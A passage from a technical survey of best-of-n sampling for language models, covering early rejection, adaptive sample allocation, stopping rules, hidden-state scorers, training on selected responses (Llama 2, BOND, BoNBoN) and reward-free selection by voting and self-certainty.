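where Δ is the smallest gap in expected early score between the best candidate and any other, and σ measures the noise. With 64 candidates and a gap of six times the noise, the limit is 0.8%. With a gap of four times the noise, it is above 100% and says nothing. In a large pool the runner-up is usually close behind the winner, so the guarantee will often be empty. Losing the winner to a close runner-up also costs little, however, and the limit doesn't take that into account.

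Early rejection can be applied to beam search, which extends several partial solutions one step at a time, keeps the best and branches from those. In experiments, this reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy.

### When early scores mislead

Early rejection can discard a response that starts badly and recovers. Suppose one candidate for a word problem sets up the wrong equation, checks its result after 300 tokens and corrects the mistake to reach the right answer. Another starts well but makes a mistake in the last line. The reward model might score the first −1 after 128 tokens and 6 at the end, and the second 2 and then 1. A program that halves the pool at 128 tokens will probably drop the first candidate permanently. Early rejection also disadvantages advice that begins with necessary background.

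Reasoning models make this more likely. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compared two ways of judging such a model's solutions from its internal states, one using the whole text, including the reasoning, and the other using only the answer written afterwards. With Qwen3-4B, the answer-only method ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 88% of the time, compared with 67% for the whole text. Li and Zhu suggest that states in the middle of the reasoning may reflect an error that the model later corrects. This doesn't measure early rejection directly, but it is a reason to be careful about stopping a reasoning model halfway.

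Another problem is that developers normally train reward models on complete responses, so text that breaks off mid-sentence is unlike anything in the training data. In the bank example, both responses scored higher once complete. If that is typical, a short response that has already ended has an advantage at a checkpoint, because the program compares its final score with the partial scores of longer responses.

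One solution is to train a scorer specifically to predict how an unfinished text will turn out. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) describes a small module that does this for reasoning problems. The module adds a special token to the end of a partial solution and converts the language model's internal state at that token into a probability of success. To label each partial solution for training, the researchers sample several continuations, for example 32, and estimate its chance of success from the results. Labeling takes a lot of compute, but a team only has to do it once.

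### Dividing samples among prompts

Speculative Rejection saves tokens within each prompt's pool of samples. Giving every prompt the same n is also wasteful, since some prompts yield a good response within a few attempts and others need many.

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts whose responses score either 1 or 0. For the easy prompt, 95% of responses score 1, and for the hard one, 5% do. The budget is 50 samples. With 25 samples each, the easy prompt is practically certain to succeed and the hard one succeeds with probability

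1 − 0.95^25 = 0.72,

for an expected total of 1.72. Suppose the program instead draws ten samples for each prompt and gives the other 30 to whichever has not yet succeeded. If the hard prompt needs them, it gets 40 attempts in all, and its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.95^40 = 0.87. The expected total is then 1.87 for the same number of samples.

Real reward models give a range of scores, so the program has to estimate how much another sample would help. The method that Raman and colleagues call AdaBoN works as follows:

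1. Draw the same number of first samples for every prompt and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's distribution of scores by placing a small bell curve on every observed score and adding the curves together.
3. Draw simulated scores from this estimate to predict the highest score after one more sample, two more and so on. This requires no further text from the language model.
4. Give the remaining samples out one at a time, always to the prompt whose expected highest score would rise the most.
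5. Generate all of these extra samples in a second parallel batch and return the best response to each prompt.

Step 4 works because each additional sample adds no more to the expected maximum than the one before. Always taking the largest next gain therefore gives the best overall division if the estimates are accurate.

The main experiments combined four language models with three reward models and used 50 batches of five prompts, with an average budget of 120 samples per prompt. AdaBoN spent 90 samples on each prompt in the first stage, which left 150 to divide among the five. The experiments added up the highest score for each prompt and compared the total with that from an equal division. AdaBoN's median win rate was between 54% and 62%, depending on the pair of models, and it did about as well as an equal division with a 20% larger budget. Win rates generally rose with the number of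 prompts in a batch. Calculating the division took less than a tenth of a second on average, whereas generating the responses took minutes.

The weakest result came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the ArmoRM reward model. Most of the score distributions for this pair had a long tail of low-scoring responses and a short tail of high-scoring ones, so further sampling was unlikely to produce a much better response.

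AdaBoN adds up scores from different prompts, which aren't comparable. If scores for one prompt range over ten points and scores for another over one, AdaBoN will favor the first, even if better answers would be equally valuable to both users. The win rate has the same problem, since it compares the same sums. AdaBoN also needs several prompts at once. Jacobson and colleagues point out that with a single prompt, it always uses the whole budget and splits it into two rounds, which takes twice as long as ordinary best-of-n without reducing the amount of computation.

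### Saving samples by waiting longer

For a single prompt, a program can save samples by stopping as soon as it finds a response that is good enough. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a classic problem in economics called Pandora's box, in which opening each box costs something and reveals a random prize. If each sample costs c, the best policy is to continue until some response reaches a threshold τ, defined by

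average of max(0, score − τ) = c.

At that threshold, the expected improvement from one more sample equals its cost.

Measuring scores as percentiles makes the saving easy to calculate. With a penalty of 0.005 per sample, the threshold is the 90th percentile. On average, the program then draws ten samples and returns a response at the 95th percentile. Best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach the same average. As the target percentile rises, the saving approaches half the samples.

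In practice, the distribution of scores is unknown, so the program has to estimate the threshold while sampling, which reduces the advantage. Kalayci and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer generations on average.

The disadvantage of the stopping rule is that it takes longer, because each response must be scored before deciding whether to draw another, whereas best-of-19 runs in one parallel batch. Generating ten responses in a row takes about ten times as long as generating one. This is acceptable for generating a dataset overnight, but not when someone is waiting for a chatbot's reply.

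Jacobson and colleagues propose a compromise. Their program draws one batch, looks at the best score and at how long the batch took, and then decides whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. There is never a third. Suppose the best response so far is at percentile u. A second batch of N samples raises the expected percentile of the final response by

N/(N+1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N+1).

The program draws the second batch only if this gain outweighs the compute for N generations and the expected wait combined.

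For example, suppose the penalty is 0.001 for each generation and 0.005 for each second of waiting, both on the percentile scale from 0 to 1. Assume that the wait doesn't depend on the size of the batch. If the first batch's best response is at the 90th percentile, the best size for a second batch is 27 samples. That batch raises the expected percentile by 0.066, and subtracting the 0.027 penalty for generations leaves 0.039. The program should therefore continue if the second batch's expected wait is less than about 7.8 seconds. If the best response were already at the 98th percentile, one more sample would raise the expected percentile by only 0.0002, which is less than the penalty for generating it, so the program would stop regardless of speed.

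The first batch's duration helps predict the second's, because a busy server or a long prompt usually slows both. The program needs no other information about the server. It estimates the percentile u from the first batch's scores, using a statistical model trained on other prompts.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulation with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. Each combination had 100 prompts, with 960 scored responses per prompt. The waiting times were artificial and averaged 5 seconds for a batch of 80. The researchers converted waiting time into an equivalent number of generations so that the two could be added. The table shows the share of this total that the two-batch rule saved while matching the reward of best-of-40. The fixed-threshold version does not depend on how long the first batch took.

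| Effect of batch size on waiting | One second of waiting costs as much as | Fixed threshold | Latency-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | Nothing | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| None | 10 generations | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| None | 100 generations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly proportional | 10 generations | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Partly proportional | 100 generations | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| Fully proportional | 10 generations | 10.3% | 14.0% |
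| Fully proportional | 100 generations | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to lie between the two extremes, and the saving there was only 2.6%. Ordinary best-of-n already runs in one round, which is hard to improve on when a second round adds a second wait. The 28.2% saving applies to a server so full that it has to process the responses more or less one at a time.

The simulated conditions also favored the latency-aware rule. Waiting times varied widely, with a standard deviation twice the mean, and the first batch showed exactly how slow the server would be for the second. A real server is less predictable. Better estimates of the percentile would increase the saving, though. With the true percentiles, it was 25% instead of 10.1% when waiting carried no penalty.

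Using percentiles avoids AdaBoN's problem of adding up scores with different scales, but it removes important differences between prompts. For every prompt, one response in ten scores above the 90th percentile, whether the responses are all excellent or mostly wrong. The rule therefore saves samples after a lucky first batch, regardless of how easy the question is.

### Scoring without rereading the text

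Even with fewer or shorter candidates, scoring takes a large share of the compute if the reward model is as big as the language model. Li and Zhu's method, HSRM, avoids running a second large model on every candidate. As a language model writes, it computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Hidden states contain some information about whether the solution is right, but ordinary best-of-n discards them.

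HSRM feeds the hidden states from the end of each reasoning step, in sequence, to a small network of about 2 million parameters, which produces one score. To train it, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions per problem from the language model and labeled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer. The loss trains the network to score every correct solution above every incorrect one for the same problem and ignores the order among correct ones.

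For a solution of 512 tokens in 20 steps, a 7-billion-parameter reward model performs about 7 × 10^12 operations. A network of 2 million parameters that processes 20 hidden states performs about 8 × 10^7, or roughly 90,000 times fewer. Li and Zhu also estimate a difference of about five orders of magnitude.

Li and Zhu tested best-of-8 on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models of four sizes. HSRM matched or beat a text-reading scorer with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations. It came close to a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on GSM8K, but the larger model was better on harder problems, especially AIME. The advantage seems to come from the hidden states. When they trained a small network of similar size on the text alone, it reached 82.2% on GSM8K with the smallest Qwen model, compared with 86.3% for the version that used hidden states.

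With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 87.1% of problems, but HSRM selected a correct one for only 56.8%.

The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which outside users don't have for most commercial models offered over the internet. In the main experiments, Li and Zhu trained a separate scorer for each language model. They tested the method only on mathematics, where a program can label the training data, so it is an open question whether hidden states are as informative about helpfulness or tone.

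In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method with a simpler scorer, which applies only linear layers to the hidden state of every token. The scorer has less than 0.005% of the parameters of the reward models they compared it with. They report that a version can also work from the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some closed models make available.

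### Savings that leave the choice unchanged

Some ways of making best-of-n more efficient don't affect which response it returns. The simplest is to generate the candidates in parallel. A server can also process the prompt once and share the result among all candidates, which helps most when the prompt is a long document. Speculative decoding, a different technique from Speculative Rejection, uses a small model to draft several tokens and the large model to check them together. Its acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities, so the individual texts may differ from run to run, but the quality of the pool doesn't change. Sun and colleagues note that teams can combine it with Speculative Rejection.

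The methods with the larger savings only approximate best-of-n sampling. Speculative Rejection can discard the response that would have scored highest. AdaBoN and the stopping rules return the highest-scoring response they have drawn, but they may draw more or fewer responses than a fixed n would. HSRM replaces the original reward model, so it can rank the same responses differently.

A team can measure the effect of early rejection before using it if it has the full set of sampled responses for each of a few hundred prompts. It may already have these from choosing a reward model. Scoring the first part of each saved response shows which candidates a given rejection rate would have stopped, how often they would have included the winner, and how much lower the replacement's reward would have been. People or an independent judge should then compare the original winners with their replacements,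 because losing a winner may do no harm if the reward model had overrated it.

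## Llama 2, BOND and training on selected responses

A team can also sample and score many responses to each training prompt before releasing a model, then train the model to produce responses like the highest-scoring ones. The released model then needs only one sample per user request. AlpacaFarm's expert iteration did this once and scored three to five points lower than best-of-n itself. Meta repeated the process over several rounds.

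### Llama 2's rounds of selection

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta trained five successive chat versions on human preferences, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. New human comparisons kept arriving during the project, so later versions had better reward models and more prompts. Meta called its main method rejection sampling fine-tuning, and a round went as follows:

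1. Draw K answers to each prompt from the most recent model.
2. Score them with the best reward model available and keep the top answer.
3. Fine-tune on the kept answers, as if people had written them.

Meta plotted the highest and median rewards in pools of up to 100 answers. The highest reward rose with pool size while the median stayed level, so the gap between them estimates how much the model could gain by imitating the highest-scoring answers. For pools of 10 to 100 answers from a model that had already been through RLHF, the best sampling temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best temperature shifted during training, so Meta had to keep adjusting it.

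Only the 70-billion-parameter model produced candidates. Meta trained the smaller models on its selected answers, which gave them examples they might never have produced themselves. Meta did not measure how much of the smaller models' improvement came from the larger model and how much from selection.

Repeated selection also made the model worse in some ways. Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the version before it, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. One likely reason is that each round trains only on the winning answers, so a skill that few of them use can fade. In later rounds, Meta added the top answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The paper reports that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures.

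Rounds of selection also compound. If fine-tuning copied best-of-n perfectly and the reward model never changed, two rounds would amount to best-of-n², because the second round picks the best of n answers that are each already the best of n. Four rounds with ten candidates each would equal best-of-10,000, well into the range where overoptimization can appear. In practice, fine-tuning copies best-of-n less exactly, and Meta kept updating its reward model. Meta also checked progress with a second reward model trained on public data. The two models' scores did not diverge, and Meta suspects that the repeated updates helped prevent this.

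Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. After that, it ran PPO on the model fine-tuned with rejection sampling before drawing new candidates. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from a fixed model, while PPO draws one answer per prompt from a model updated at the previous step. PPO on the largest model ran for 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours in total.

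The final version won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the judge. On a different set of prompts, human judges preferred the 70B model 36% of the time and declared a tie 31.5% of the time, a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half. Neither figure isolates the effect of selection, because the final model was also trained with PPO.

### Matching the whole distribution

Fine-tuning on winners uses one answer per prompt and discards any information in the losing answers. In *BOND* (best-of-n distillation), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) instead train a model to match the full probability distribution of best-of-n's answers.

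The multiplier n·u^(n−1) gives the target. With n = 4, a response at the 90th percentile should become 2.9 times as likely as under the reference model, a median one half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile 250 times less likely. BOND adjusts the model's weights to bring its probabilities as close as possible to these, measuring the distance in both directions:

loss = (1 − w) · KL(best-of-n ‖ model) + w · KL(model ‖ best-of-n)

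The first term is large when the model rarely gives answers that best-of-n would return. Minimizing it alone is the same as fine-tuning on winners, and tends to spread the model's probability too widely. The second term is large when the model gives answers that best-of-n would rarely return. Minimizing it alone can narrow the model to a few kinds of answer. In summarization tests with n = 8, weighting the two terms equally reduced both. It also raised the percentiles of the model's answers about as much as using the second term alone, while using the first term alone raised them less.

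Minimizing the second term is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model's own answers receive a reward of log u. This reward discourages bad answers more than it favors excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median raises it by 1.61, while moving from the median to the 90th percentile raises it by only 0.59. The reward also depends only on how answers rank, not on the size of their scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make it harder to exploit. The protection can only be partial, because ordinary best-of-n also depends only on ranks and still overoptimizes.

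To estimate an answer's percentile, the program draws more answers to the same prompt from the reference model and counts how many score no higher. If 12 of 16 do, the estimate is 0.75. The summarization tests used 16 answers, which is crude but adequate for small n. An error in the percentile distorts the multiplier much more when n is large. Mistaking the 90th percentile for the 95th makes the multiplier 18% too large at n = 4 and 30 times too large at n = 64.

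A large n also means drawing many samples to get each winning response, and too large an n leads to overoptimization, so BOND proceeds in small steps. It trains the model to match best-of-2 sampling from an "anchor", which starts as the reference model, then moves the anchor toward the improved model and repeats. Three perfect rounds would equal best-of-8, and four would equal best-of-16.

The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt at each step:

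1. Draw two answers from the anchor and one from the model in training.
2. Train the model to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers.
3. Give the model's own answer a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model, then move the anchor's weights slightly toward the model's, for example by 2% of the difference.

The reward is set so that a median answer gets the right value, log 0.5 (about −0.69), on average. Such an answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, when it receives −2.77, and a quarter of −2.77 is about −0.69.

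Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, on Google's Gemma 7B. They ran REINFORCE with four strengths of KL penalty, from 0.001 to 1, and J-BOND reached a higher reward than all four runs at the same KL divergence. The reward was measured with the model used in training, so it cannot reveal overoptimization. J-BOND also did better on independent tests, but by varying margins. It solved 54.2% of GSM8K problems and 28% of MATH problems, compared with 45.4% and 26.8% for REINFORCE. When Gemini rated the answers against those of other companies' models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, J-BOND scored 0.01 to 0.03 points higher than REINFORCE. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

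### Variational best-of-n and BoNBoN

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) aim at the same target but optimize only the second of BOND's two terms, using PPO. They fix n in advance and estimate the percentiles before training starts. Raising n then requires no additional samples, because n only changes the weight given to the percentiles.

The first experiment trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, varying the strength of each training method. Half of the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO and 4% from PPO. Fine-tuning on winners alone gave poor trade-offs. On Reddit summaries, with n = 100 and a larger reward model as the judge, variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and did about as well at higher ones. Ordinary best-of-100 scored highest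 throughout, so training lost some of its benefit.

BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues proposed alongside their proof about best-of-n's win rate, also learns from the worst candidate. One part of its loss imitates the best answer in each pool. The other part sets how far apart the best and worst should be. Under exact best-of-n, the logarithm of the multiplier is higher for the best candidate than for the worst by an average of

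(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 5.5 for n = 4. BoNBoN trains toward this gap, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Gui and colleagues report high win rates with little change to other features of the text. In the experiments of Amini and colleagues, however, BoNBoN supplied only 4% of the best trade-offs on movie reviews, and its summaries got much worse at high temperatures.

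### What best-of-n preference pairs teach

Many teams use the pool of candidate responses to build preference pairs. The best candidate becomes the chosen response, and either the worst or a random other candidate becomes the rejected one. Teams can then use the pairs to train a reward model or, through DPO, the language model.

The learned score (n − 1)·log u, which Pukdee and colleagues derived in May 2026, applies when the rejected response is an independent random sample. If it is the worst of a separate pool of n, the score becomes

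(n − 1) · log( u/(1 − u) ).

Both formulas rank responses correctly, but they space them very differently. The table shows the gaps in learned score for n = 4.

| Responses compared | Rejected response is random | Rejected response is the worst of n |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile and median | 4.83 | 6.59 |
| Median and 90th percentile | 1.76 | 6.59 |
| 90th and 99th percentiles | 0.29 | 7.19 |

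The reward model learns mostly to avoid bad answers when the rejected responses are random, and also learns to separate good answers from excellent ones when the rejected responses are the worst ones. The gap doesn't show how strongly people prefer one answer to the other in either case, because the formulas contain only ranks and n. Two nearly equal answers can have a large gap if many others rank between them.

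The spacing matters when DPO uses these pairs because its ideal solution divides the learned score by β. With random rejected responses, it therefore multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to u^((n−1)/β). With n = 4 and β = 0.1, that is the multiplier for best-of-31, so a team trying to teach its model best-of-4 may be training it toward much stronger selection.

These formulas assume that the two responses in a pair are independent. In practice both come from the same pool, and the chosen response always outranks the rejected one, so a sufficiently flexible model could keep reducing the loss forever by widening the gap between the two scores in every pair. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, for models with bounded scores, the result approaches the formulas as n grows.

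They also tested how large n should be, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a strong reward model as the source of truth. Training on 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with n = 2, although it took twice as many generated answers. They therefore recommend a large n when labels are scarce. They estimate that finding the best of n takes about log₂ n comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons in total. Someone comparing two answers at a time would need 30,720 comparisons for the smaller dataset and 8,192 for the larger one. The larger n therefore saves labeling effort only if people can spot the best of 16 at a glance, as they might with images.

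The mix of candidates also matters. On a safety dataset, accuracy rose when the researchers increased the share of low-scoring responses in the pool, and fell substantially when they increased the share of high-scoring ones. They attribute this to mediocre responses filling the space between harmful and acceptable ones, which widens the learned gap between the two.

### Selection in later training reports

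Meta used the method again for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and used a reward model to select one for fine-tuning.

*Command A* (2025), a report from Cohere, describes reward-model selection at several points in training. To teach the model to follow instructions, Cohere scored answers from different training checkpoints together with human-written ones and turned the results into fine-tuning examples and preference pairs. It then retrained the model and repeated the process. Cohere kept human answers in the data wherever the models failed to write a good one. This addresses a weakness of ordinary best-of-n, which returns one of its candidates even when all of them are bad.

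For its 23 languages, Cohere collected answers to each prompt from all of its specialized models and trained on the highest-scoring one. Human evaluators found that such answers could match or beat the human-written references in many multilingual datasets. In the final phase, which was meant to improve the model's writing style, Cohere first fine-tuned on best-of-n answers, then alternated between training on fixed preference data and reinforcement learning until human ratings stopped improving. The report does not separate the effect of the best-of-n stage from that of the later stages.

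When a program can check answers, it can replace the reward model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents in the physical world. Its training includes a selection stage between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes reasoned solutions, and the developers keep those with correct answers, favoring questions on which the model's attempts agree. They then train the original pretrained checkpoint on these solutions.

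Fine-tuning does not require this kind of selection. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon on 9 million public examples without generating new answers, although other models had written many of those examples. They left training on a preference reward until last because judgments of open-ended quality are the easiest to exploit, and training on them late limits the model's exposure to them. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53%.

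### What a trained model gives up

A product that runs best-of-n can draw 4 candidates for a casual question and 64 for a difficult one, or turn selection off when its servers are busy. Training on selected responses fixes the strength of selection in advance. Developers can still draw several answers from the trained model and select among them, but WebGPT's results suggest that combining training and selection against the same reward model brings little extra benefit.

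Training may still make better use of the available examples. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, compares in theory how fine-tuning on good examples and best-of-n with a learned reward model perform at generating bit strings. When the model can represent the correct solution, fine-tuning learns faster because long responses slow it down less. When the model cannot represent the solution, which approach does better depends on how the model falls short.

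Training on selected responses also builds the reward model's errors into the trained model's weights. If the reward model overrated long answers, the trained model keeps writing them until the team retrains it, even if the reward model is replaced. It may do so even on kinds of prompts that the reward model never scored. In a project like Llama 2, where the smaller models learn from the largest one's selected answers, the same bias can reach every model in the family. Keeping the original candidate pools makes a correction easier, because the team can rescore them with a better reward model and repeat the fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint without generating new answers.

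## Self-certainty and selection without a reward model

Nearly every form of best-of-n needs a reward model to select responses, and so does training a model on selected responses. A reward model requires thousands of human comparisons, uses memory and compute, and makes errors, and selection tends to favor the responses it overrates. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose among candidates with only the language model itself, or with a program that checks its output.

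### Taking the most common answer

The simplest signal is agreement among the candidates. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that samples many solutions with written-out reasoning and returns the most common final answer. It relies on the idea that a hard problem usually has several valid routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. The method improved accuracy on all four models tested, which had 20 billion to 540 billion parameters. With the largest, Google's PaLM, a vote among 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

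In one GSM8K problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that, so 16 glasses cost $64 (eight at $5 and eight at $3). The table shows two invented pools of ten answers.

| | $64 (right) | $50 | $12.50 | Other answers, one vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second pool | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the first pool, the right answer wins even though six of the ten solutions are wrong, because the wrong ones have different answers. In the second, $50 wins because five solutions make the same mistake of counting $5 for the first glass and $3 for each of the other 15.

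Drawing more samples makes the vote more reliable only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%, the vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 samples, 90% with 41 and 98% with 101. Reversing the two probabilities changes these figures to 25%, 10% and 2%.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports that voting can lower the accuracy of small models for this reason, and that changing the number of samples does not fix the problem. The paper instead trains a gate, a small classifier that decides for each prompt whether to vote or keep the model's single answer. The best gates skipped voting on 59% to 100% of prompts in the Qwen settings and 10% to 58% in the Gemma settings. The paper also suggests checking best-of-n by counting how often selection replaces a correct single answer with a wrong one.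 The share of prompts where this happens equals how much a perfect gate would improve accuracy over always selecting.

Best-of-n can select a bad candidate if the reward model scores that one candidate too highly. Voting limits the effect of any single candidate to one vote, but it ignores evidence that some solutions are better than others. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* combines the two methods by grouping candidates with the same final answer and scoring each group by both its size and its total reward.

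No rule can choose a right answer that isn't in the pool of samples. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found this limit on selection in competition mathematics. On factual questions, the vote can also miss a right answer that is in the pool. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with 32 samples per question. The pool contained a right answer for 24.6% of the questions, but the vote chose one for only 7.7%.

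### Agreement between longer texts

Two letters or summaries are almost never identical, so a vote between them would usually be a tie. Minimum Bayes risk selection replaces identity with similarity. It returns the candidate with the highest

average similarity to the other candidates.

In statistics, Bayes risk means expected loss. Here the other candidates stand for the texts that might be right, and the loss is the difference between the chosen text and each of them. If similarity is 1 when two candidates' final answers match and 0 otherwise, choosing the candidate with the lowest Bayes risk is the same as taking a majority vote.

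Suppose a user asks what to do about a sore knee. Replies A, B and C recommend rest and ice, and reply D asks whether the knee is hot and swollen, which could mean an infection. The similarities between the replies are invented for this example.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 | 0.53 |
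| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.27 |

The rule returns A and ranks D last, although a doctor might consider D the best reply. Jinnai and colleagues' regularized best-of-n adds this kind of similarity bonus to the reward model's score. Without that score, the method reduces to minimum Bayes risk selection.

The right measure of similarity depends on the task. Two programs can look different but do the same thing. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes MBR-Exec, a 2022 method that runs candidate programs on test inputs and selects among them by how well their behavior agrees. The method doesn't require the correct outputs.

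Universal self-consistency uses the language model to compare the candidates. The model receives a prompt containing a numbered list of all the candidates and an instruction to select the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". This works for any kind of text, but the candidates have to fit into a single prompt, and the model has to be good at comparing them.

### How self-certainty works

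Scoring each candidate separately avoids these comparisons. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) calculates such a score from the next-token probabilities the language model produces while writing, so the scoring requires almost no extra computation.

At each position, the model gives a probability p_j to every one of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The score for that position is

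−(1/V) × [ log(V·p_1) + log(V·p_2) + … + log(V·p_V) ].

Self-certainty is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over tokens and the model's own distribution, averaged over all positions in the response.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to a vocabulary of four words. The logarithm of 4 × 0.7 is 1.03, and the logarithm of 4 × 0.1 is −0.92. Adding the first to three times the second gives −1.72, and dividing by −4 gives a self-certainty of 0.43. The table shows three other cases.

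| Probabilities of the four words | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.485, 0.485, 0.015, 0.015 | 1.08 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

In the third row, the model splits its probability evenly between two words, yet the score is more than twice that of the second row, where one word is clearly ahead. The formula weights all words equally, so the score mostly reflects how little probability the model gives the unlikely ones.

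This effect is much stronger with a real vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and its responses in the paper typically score around 17. At that score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 3 in ten trillion, and the few plausible next words hardly affect it. The score at a position also doesn't depend on which token the program picked there, so an odd word lowers self-certainty only if it makes the later predictions less concentrated.

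Averaging over tokens prevents a response from scoring higher just because it is longer. Kang and colleagues argue that the average still works when a response contains a single fatal mistake, because an early mistake reduces the model's certainty about everything that follows. Users of process reward models often take the lowest step score instead, because an average might hide such a mistake.

They illustrate this with two attempts to solve x² − 12x + 16 = 0. The first wrongly factors the left side as (x − 4)(x − 4), then draws the conclusion that follows, x = 4. The second uses the quadratic formula. The self-certainty scores for the two steps are 14.98 and 13.91 in the first attempt, and 16.92 and 17.01 in the second. Perplexity, an older measure based on the probabilities of the tokens picked, slightly favors the wrong attempt.

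The researchers compared several confidence measures on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems released after the model they tested. Longer responses tended to score higher on every measure except self-certainty. Selections made with self-certainty kept improving up to n = 64, while those made with the other measures leveled off or got worse after n = 16.

### Combining certainty with votes

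Neither self-certainty nor a simple vote selects the correct answer from the paper's six solutions to the problem about the glasses. The most certain solution wrongly treats the prices as a geometric series and gets $12.50, so self-certainty selects that answer. The next two solutions get the correct answer, $64. The three least certain get $50, which wins the vote.

Kang and colleagues therefore give more votes to more certain candidates, as in a Borda count, an election method based on rankings. The candidate at rank r among n contributes

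(n − r + 1)^p

votes to its final answer. With p = 0, this is an ordinary vote, and with a very large p, the most certain candidate always wins. The table shows the totals for the six answers.

| p | $12.50 | $64 (right) | $50 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | $50 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | $50 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | $64 |
| 2 | 36 | 41 | 14 | $64 |
| 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 | $12.50 |

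The paper uses p = 1 for this example. Its rule of thumb for pools of up to 16 candidates is p = 0.3, which returns the wrong answer here. For 32 or more candidates, the rule of thumb is p = 1.2, but the researchers advise tuning p on a few hundred problems from the task.

### Accuracy against voting and reward models

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems and on CRUXEval-O, in which the model must predict the output of short Python programs. The paper's later conference version adds two reward models, one with 3 billion parameters that scores finished responses and one with 7 billion that scores each step of a mathematical solution. The table gives accuracy in percent at the largest n tested.

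| Method | LiveBench-Math, n = 32 | GSM8K, n = 64 | MATH, n = 64 | CRUXEval-O, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Universal self-consistency | – | 85.7 | – | 41.3 |
| Self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Ranked vote, p = 1.2 | 26.7 | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |
| Reward model, whole response | – | 89.9 | – | 39.6 |
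| Reward model, each step | – | 95.2 | – | 48.6 |

Selecting by self-certainty is clearly more accurate than taking the first usable answer, but less accurate than a plain majority vote on all four tests. Ranked voting adds at most 0.7 points to the plain vote, so most of the combined method's accuracy comes from agreement among the candidates.

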